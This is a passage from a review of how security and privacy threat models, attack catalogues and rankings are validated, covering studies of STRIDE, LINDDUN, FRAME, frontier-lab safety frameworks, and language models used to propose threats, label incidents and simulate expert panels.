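The study can't show whether STRIDE helped, because no team worked without it. The graders also counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the threat trees, so a real attack that a student identified but the trees lacked would have counted as a false positive. Recall here therefore measures how thoroughly students applied the catalogue, and gaps in the catalogue could not lower it.

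The third-year results suggest a possible benefit. The four teams wrote security requirements for login and access before and after using STRIDE. At first, all of them assumed that the system had some way to check who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real service. Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the same system a second time, which is why a control group matters.

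### LINDDUN and three privacy experts

LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE with its own catalogue of threat trees, covering problems such as linking separate records to one person. In a study of 54 students in 27 teams, who analysed a smart metering system for electricity and other utilities, average precision was 0.71 and average recall was 0.56. The students were again overconfident, and 73% believed they had found all the important threats.

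LINDDUN's developers then tested the catalogue itself. Three privacy researchers who didn't know the method spent about a week analysing the same metering system, each working alone. Two specialists in LINDDUN, including one of its inventors, applied the method as thoroughly as they could. After the developers removed duplicates and unrealistic entries, the results were:

| Who found the threat | Number of threats |
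|---|---|
| Both the privacy experts and the LINDDUN specialists | 11 |
| Only the LINDDUN specialists | 11 |
| Only the privacy experts | 13 |
| Total | 35 |

Even when experts used it, the catalogue led to only 22 of the 35 threats (63%). The developers had hoped for at least 80%. One threat it missed was that someone could deduce new facts about people from data that might be anonymous. All three privacy experts had listed this threat, and the developers later extended the catalogue.

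The privacy experts found 24 of the 35 threats, or 69%, so the catalogue would have added about as much to their lists as they added to it. The experts also differed a great deal. Only three threats appeared on all three of their lists, and only the most senior expert considered harm to society as well as to individual customers.

The two groups together probably missed some threats too. One group found 24, the other found 22, and 11 were on both lists, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is (24 × 22)/11 = 48, which leaves 13 that neither group found. This estimate may be too high, because the groups' different training could have reduced the overlap.

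This is a much better test of a catalogue than asking the three experts whether it looked complete. But it involved five people and one system, and LINDDUN's developers decided which of the experts' threats to accept.

### Comparing one method with another

Security practitioners are harder to recruit than students, so studies of them tend to be small. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) asked two teams, seven people in total, to analyse a mobile app that updates vehicle software. One team used STRIDE, which lists threats first and ranks them afterwards. The other used a variant that starts with the most important assets and looks only for threats to those.

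The teams found correct threats at about the same rate, but the team that started with important assets found twice as many high-priority ones. A count of threats alone would not have shown this difference. Because only one team used each method, we can't tell whether the method or the people made the difference. The team that started with assets also had four members rather than three, although the fourth was a trainee.

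*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) also compared two ways of applying STRIDE. Most of its participants were new to threat modelling, so the result may not hold for experienced teams.

There is less evidence for machine-learning systems. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues searched for threat-modelling methods that suit such systems and selected eight papers from 337 candidates (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026). Six reported a case study of their method, one a proof of concept, and one a usability study. The review lists none as a controlled experiment.

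Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then applied three of the methods to a small company's system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. They checked the resulting threats against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and found weak coverage of supply chains and of security problems that involve people's behaviour. This check couldn't reveal missed threats that the OWASP list also omits.

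Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated statements about each method on a six-point scale, including that it had "surfaced threats we would likely have missed otherwise". That is the right question, but the developers had not used the methods or first written their own list of threats, so they could only guess at what they would have missed.

### Six systems and the FRAME study

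*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a program that ranks attacks on a particular machine-learning system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker. The program scores each attack on its list by how feasible it is, how much harm it would do, and how often it has succeeded in published research.

Shapira and colleagues tried it on six deployed systems: a model that scores product reviews, a malware detector for email, a traffic controller for mobile networks, an image-quality ranker, a controller for satellite beams, and a model that judges whether products are relevant. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system acted as its owners. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning also discussed the results and together filled in one questionnaire for each system.

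| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System owners | Whether the top five attacks were the greatest risks (agree or disagree) | They agreed for all six systems |
| Specialists | How well the ranking matched real risks (1 to 10) | 9 on average |
| Specialists | Whether the top five attacks were relevant | "Agree" or "strongly agree" for every system |
| Specialists | Whether the ranking covered integrity, privacy and availability | Yes for most systems |
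| Specialists | How accurate each top-five attack's score was (1 to 10) | 9.2 on average |
| Specialists | How relevant each top-five attack was (1 to 10) | 8.9 on average |

Asking owners and specialists separately was sensible because they know different things. The owners of the review-scoring model explained that manipulated reviews would damage the platform's credibility, whereas people would quickly notice a slowdown. The specialists pointed out that the questionnaire should ask how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch one that needs many.

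The scores are weak evidence. Shapira and colleagues describe the specialists' support as "independent agreement", but the specialists had already seen the ranking, so anchoring could explain some of the agreement. The three specialists also answered jointly, which hides any differences among them. Both groups concentrated on the top five attacks, so the study does not measure recall.

A stronger test would have owners and specialists write down their own top five attacks before they see FRAME's. If the list has 20 attacks, two top fives chosen at random share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 attacks on average, so four matches would be far more than expected by chance. The researchers could also show some specialists a ranking in shuffled order. If those specialists also rate it 8 or 9 out of 10, the original 9 is little evidence that FRAME's ranking is good.

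### What a ranking adds to a list

An earlier ranking by Bitton, Maman, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, used the analytic hierarchy process. In this method, experts compare attributes of attacks two at a time and state how much more important one is than the other. Their comparisons are converted into weights, which are used to calculate a severity score for each attack. The scores therefore summarise expert opinion and aren't evidence that high-scoring attacks do more damage.

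A small example with two attributes, harm and ease, shows how much the weights matter. On a scale of 1 to 10, a malicious model file scores 9 for harm and 3 for ease. A user's attempt to talk the chatbot into a refund scores 3 and 9. An expert who considers harm three times as important as ease gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

malicious file: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5

refund request: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5

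An expert with the opposite view gets scores of 4.5 and 7.5. If the two experts' opinions count equally, the combined weights are 0.5 each and both attacks score 6. Neither expert thinks the attacks are equally severe, so a published ranking should include the range of weights as well as the combined score.

Experts also need to know which criterion to use when ranking. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work on AI security. A national strategy to deter attacks ranked first for importance, while a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Similarly, the most severe attack on a chatbot may not be the one a team should address first.

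A ranking helps a team that can deal with only a few threats. It can't make up for an attack that the list omits, and its precise scores may distract from the omission by making the list look complete. For a reviewer, the unranked parts of the paper by Bitton and colleagues may be more useful. These parts list 15 assets in a typical machine-learning system and 11 kinds of access that an attacker might have, such as seeing only a model's decision or also seeing how confident the model was.

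### Threat models in frontier safety frameworks

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The threat models behind these frameworks help determine which dangerous abilities a company tests for and which safeguards it builds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Under the criterion on outside validation of threat models, a company gets credit if independent experts review a finished threat model, but not if experts only help to write it. This distinction is sound, because an expert who helps to write a threat model may improve it a great deal but will tend to share its assumptions and has a stake in its reputation.

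Only Anthropic stood out on this criterion, and only for the security of its models against theft. In its policy, Anthropic said it expected security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling". It did not say this about its main categories of risk, although it committed to making a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and consequential threats. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

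Meta and xAI gave outsiders the most to examine. Meta published specific scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help, and xAI published the main steps in a biological or chemical weapons scenario. No company published probability or severity scores for its threat models, and none committed to updating them with red-team findings.

These results describe documents, so they may miss outside reviewers whom a company uses but doesn't mention in its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that detailed commitments can create legal liability. Their scores can also be too generous, because a company can earn credit for a review even if it chooses poor reviewers.

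The most serious objection to outside review is that a detailed account of how to steal a model or build a weapon could help someone do it. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but reviewers can work under a confidentiality agreement. The company could then publish the reviewers' names, what they were able to examine, and how many of their objections remain unresolved. Some reviewers might also need secret information from governments. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which would help reviewers with the right clearance.

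Cost is a weaker objection for these companies. The LINDDUN comparison took three experts about a week each, and a review 20 times as large would still cost far less than developing a frontier model. Three specialists for a week may be too expensive for the company with the customer-service chatbot, but it could pay one outsider for a day to review only the attackers and threats that the team ruled out.

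Expert disagreement makes threat models harder to review. Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that research into the likelihood of such harm is immature. Experts do disagree about that likelihood, and a review won't settle it. But reviewers can still check whether a proposed route to harm is technically possible, whether it skips a step, and whether the company's reason for excluding a threat still holds. The privacy experts in the LINDDUN study disagreed widely about what to list, but the threats they added improved the catalogue.

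### An experiment to settle the question

None of these studies compares people who have a given attack catalogue with similar people who don't. An experiment on two catalogues for machine-learning systems, A and B, could work like this:

1. Recruit security teams, group them by experience, and randomly give each team catalogue A, catalogue B or neither. All teams get the same description of a system, the same amount of training and the same time limit.
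2. Have experts who use neither catalogue write a reference list. Where possible, a red team should confirm on a copy of the system that the attacks work.
3. Ask an editor to rewrite all the teams' threats in one format, without names or codes that reveal the catalogue, and to mix in some bogus threats.
4. Have two graders independently mark each threat as valid or invalid, and rate its severity, without knowing which team it came from.
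5. Add any valid new threats to the reference list, then calculate each team's precision, weighted recall and time per valid threat.

The bogus threats test the graders, since someone who accepts most of them is too lenient. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security* (2024) used a similar mixture for a different purpose. Its pilot gave participants five realistic and five bogus threats for each of two systems and asked them to pick out the realistic ones.

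*Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a comparable experiment on penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with a language model and the other to work without one. Participants had eight hours, and the researchers scored the severity of their findings using a standard method.

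The catalogue experiment would probably have to be larger. In the STRIDE study, recall varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many teams in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.20 in recall requires about 25 teams per group, or 75 across all three groups. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 98 teams per group, which is probably unrealistic. Recruitment would be easier if participants worked alone, but most companies build threat models in teams.

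Researchers should report results separately for threats that a catalogue contains and threats that it lacks. Some LINDDUN users worried that the catalogue would limit their creativity. If teams with catalogue A find more of the threats it contains but fewer of those it lacks than teams with no catalogue, the worry is justified. The users suggested brainstorming first and then using the catalogue to look for gaps, which a fourth group could test.

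If both catalogues help equally, the benefit may come from having any organised list, and a company might as well choose the shorter one. If neither helps, the catalogues may still be useful to beginners, since experienced teams will remember much of the OWASP list without a copy. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on a different kind of system, because a catalogue that helps with a chatbot may be of little use for a self-driving car.

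## Language models as threat writers and reviewers

Expert reviewers are slow, expensive and hard to find, so researchers have started giving parts of their work to language models. A model can propose threats, sort attacks into classes or take a seat on a panel, and people need to check different things in each case:

| Job | What people put in | What comes out | What people must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
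| Proposing threats | A diagram or description of a system | A list of attack scenarios | Whether each attack could happen, and which attacks are missing |
| Sorting attacks | Reports of attacks and definitions of the classes | A label for each report | Whether the labels match those of people who haven't seen them |
| Standing in for panel members | A question, some evidence and an invented professional role | Estimates or ratings, with reasons | Whether the answers fit known facts, and whether the simulated experts share the same errors |

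### Proposing threats

In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe a threat-modelling tool they built at the bank JP Morgan Chase. A user uploads a diagram of a system, and a language model turns it into a written description. The model then lists threat scenarios and labels each one with STRIDE categories, using prompts that include advice from the bank's own threat modellers. The tool takes minutes, compared with weeks or months for the manual process.

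Eight of the bank's experts tested the tool on eight real banking systems. Each expert reviewed one system, for which they had already written a threat model by hand. The tool, running on GPT-4-Turbo, produced between 28 and 35 scenarios per system. Experts rated how realistic each one was and separately flagged false positives:

| Is the scenario realistic? | Scenarios | Flagged as false positives |
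|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 142 | 16 |
| Neutral | 31 | 3 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 73 | 66 |
| Total | 246 | 85 |

About 65% of the scenarios passed review, which is respectable for an old model. Experts called 16 scenarios both realistic and false, which suggests that the two questions weren't entirely clear.

The experts could also correct the categories. Seven of the eight changed nothing across at least 211 scenarios, while the eighth changed nearly a quarter of the STRIDE decisions. Crossman and colleagues took this to mean that the labels needed little correction. But the experts saw the tool's labels first, so anchoring probably made them agree more often.

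These ratings don't measure how many threats the tool missed. Suppose that 20 of its 30 scenarios for a system are valid. If the system faces 25 threats, recall is 80%, and if it faces 100, recall is 20%. The expert would give the scenarios the same ratings in both cases. Crossman and colleagues didn't use the handwritten threat models as a standard because the experts' methods varied too much, but each expert could still have checked which of their own threats the tool had found.

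Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured omissions using two applications whose developers had deliberately included security flaws for people to practise on. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the list of flaws, to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one proposed threat described it.

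The larger application, a mock bank, had 63 known flaws. Microsoft's tool covered 35 of them and missed all ten in the bank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only a diagram. With two different amounts of project documentation, it covered 54 and 52, and the two results together covered 58.

The combined result also shows why repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for independent reviewers. If the two runs covered 54 and 52 flaws and 58 between them, they had 48 in common. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of (54 × 52)/48 = 58.5 flaws, which would leave almost none to find, but five remained.

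Adamov and colleagues measured coverage but not false alarms, so a tool could score well by listing every possible threat. They relied on a language model to remove invented threats before scoring. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have learned about their flaws in training, although the researchers changed the names to reduce this risk.

Language models have done less well in comparisons with human threat modellers. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools did particularly badly on expert-level threats, though newer models may do better. Human lists also have gaps. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* used 24 system descriptions and 745 known threats, and the language models it tested proposed some plausible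 threats that weren't on the list. A team should therefore write its own list before reading the model's, then investigate the threats that appear on only one of them.

### Sorting attacks

ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 0.55 in the incident-reporting study by Bieringer and colleagues, so a team should test a model before relying on its labels. A reasonable test has five steps:

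1. Draw a random sample of reports, and add extra examples of rare classes.
2. Have at least two people label them independently, without seeing the model's labels.
3. Use some of the reports to improve the prompt, and set the rest aside.
4. Run the final prompt on the reports set aside. Compare the model's agreement with each person to the agreement between the people.
5. Repeat the comparison for each class.

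People often refine a prompt without then testing it on new cases. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify the work tasks involved in AI incidents. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's kappa against two researchers' agreed labels was 0.76. The researchers then refined the prompt and ran it on the same 100 incidents, and kappa rose to 0.97. That exceeds the 0.89 between the two researchers, but it may partly reflect a prompt that suits those 100 incidents. The study had 286 incidents, so the researchers could have tested the refined prompt on incidents outside the sample.

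A model can legitimately agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each mislabel 15 of 100 reports, and never the same ones. They agree on 70, but a model that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them on 85. Popchanovska and colleagues found this pattern when a model sorted responses to AI incidents. Overall, kappa was 0.76 between the two human annotators, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. But for one category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was only 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them. Someone who relied on the overall kappa would trust the model's labels in a category that the annotators didn't apply consistently.

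A model can also agree with people more than they agree with each other if they have seen its answers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports this pattern, but one person matched the model perfectly on one measure. The paper treats the perfect match as a possible leak of the model's labels and doesn't rely on the result.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more formal test. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person does. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical if experts label only the attacks they know about.

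*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. For example, if each item has three human labels, the test replaces one with the model's and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and may rise to 0.33, so alpha with the model must not fall below 0.67. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

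About 100 items are often enough to test a model. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, Omar and colleagues found that models passed in 35% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt and 47% with the best of five prompts. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one catalogue is little reason to trust the model on another.

Like kappa, these tests can't detect a mistake that the model shares with people. If a team compares only the main label for each attack, the tests also won't show that the model left out other classes that apply. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. They nearly always labelled one kind of eavesdropping as information disclosure but omitted spoofing and tampering, which also applied.

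### Standing in for panel members

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran Delphi studies in which language models played all the panellists and the organiser. They assigned a model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. In each role, the model gave an estimate with reasons and could revise it after the usual anonymous feedback. The questions were numerical, such as the probability that an attacker with AI help succeeds in developing malware, so the study doesn't show whether a simulated panel can find gaps in a threat catalogue.

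Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on questions with known answers. The panels predicted how well an AI agent had done on a set of hacking tasks, based on other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the tasks. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels' estimates of the malware probability differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and the Opus panel by 12.8. The models did worse on open-ended quantities. For the number of attackers who would be active if they had very capable AI, the median estimate was 30 from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus.

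The invented roles added little variety. In a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. A team that ran only one of the models would see almost no disagreement and could mistake that for certainty.

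The feedback also spread an error. One question asked for the average ransom. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five Opus experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth started from $575,000 but cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom". Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded and reran the question. Every simulated expert then started within 6% of $550,000.

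Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, kept human experts and added a model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a separate respondent. Their topics were health and fitness, not security. The study had three phases:

| Phase | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past studies | Gemini answered questions from six published expert statements, using older evidence | Full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions |
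| New comparison | Gemini and six sleep specialists separately rated 20 statements about insomnia | Gemini matched the majority's direction on 19 |
| Full use | Two panels of six senior experts gave advice on endurance and strength training, with Gemini's answers for comparison | The endurance panel reached consensus on 132 of 143 items; Gemini differed from the strength panel on 4 of 159 |

The first result is the weakest. The paper's discussion gives a different figure for it, 84% of 32 items. The published statements predate Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model may have learned their conclusions in training, even though its instructions limited it to older evidence. A single facilitator also chose the evidence, prompted the model and judged whether its answers agreed with the experts'.

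Gemini disagreed with the sleep specialists on only one statement, but its reasoning differed from theirs more than its answers did. The specialists drew on practical constraints and their experience with patients, and Gemini drew on neither. On the statement where they disagreed, Gemini endorsed a class of sleeping drugs without reservation, whereas the specialists were cautious about long-term data. Something similar could happen with an attack catalogue. A model may be able to describe every published attack on chatbots but not be able to tell that a company's logs omit the information needed to classify one.

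### Are ten simulated experts worth ten?

Repeating the malware study with a panel simulated by GPT-5.1 cost Lorenz and Fritz $1.69 and took five minutes. A three-round study with people typically takes three to four months, long enough for MITRE to release three or four new versions of ATLAS. A team can also rerun a simulated panel after correcting a question or adding evidence without carrying over the previous answers, which human experts would remember.

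The main objection is that models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

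A formula from survey statistics converts this similarity into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

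Using models from different companies has limited benefit. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a bigger difference, with 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. By those figures, ten simulated experts from one family are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and ten from different families to 2.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

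People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on the same tasks. Human panels should therefore be chosen carefully, but by that estimate they are still about twice as informative as the panel of models. For a catalogue, a simulated panel is best used to test questions and suggest gaps before the human review, and its approval should count for very little.

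### When models check their own work

The risk is greatest when a team uses one family of models to write a catalogue, label incidents with it and review the result. Suppose a model writes the six classes for the chatbot and omits malicious model files. Given a report of such a file, it labels the incident as data poisoning, the closest class. When the team asks whether the catalogue is complete, the model returns yes because every incident has a class, so neither the labels nor the review reveals the omission.

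If each stage had a 10% chance of missing the problem, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if a single blind spot caused all three failures.

Published studies have some of this circularity. Nguyen and colleagues scored other frameworks against a list of 193 threats that a model had proposed. Lambros and Wilson used three models to classify incidents, and their human reviewer saw the models' answers before making a final decision. Lorenz and Fritz used a newer GPT model to analyse the reasons GPT-5.1 and the other panels gave, and acknowledge that this could introduce some bias.

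The best way to avoid this circularity is to use facts that no model supplied, such as the planted flaws in the mock bank or a red team's record of its own attacks. Teams without such records can have people list attacks and label a sample of incidents before seeing any model's output. They can also add to the sample a few real incidents that fit no class, to test whether the model ever outputs "none".

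Teams that use several models to label incidents often have people review only the incidents on which the models disagree. This saves time, but it hides the errors that the models share. In Kohli's study, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed all of those errors. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous labels. Assigning the writing, labelling and judging to models from different companies is also worthwhile, but their errors are too correlated for this to replace human checks.
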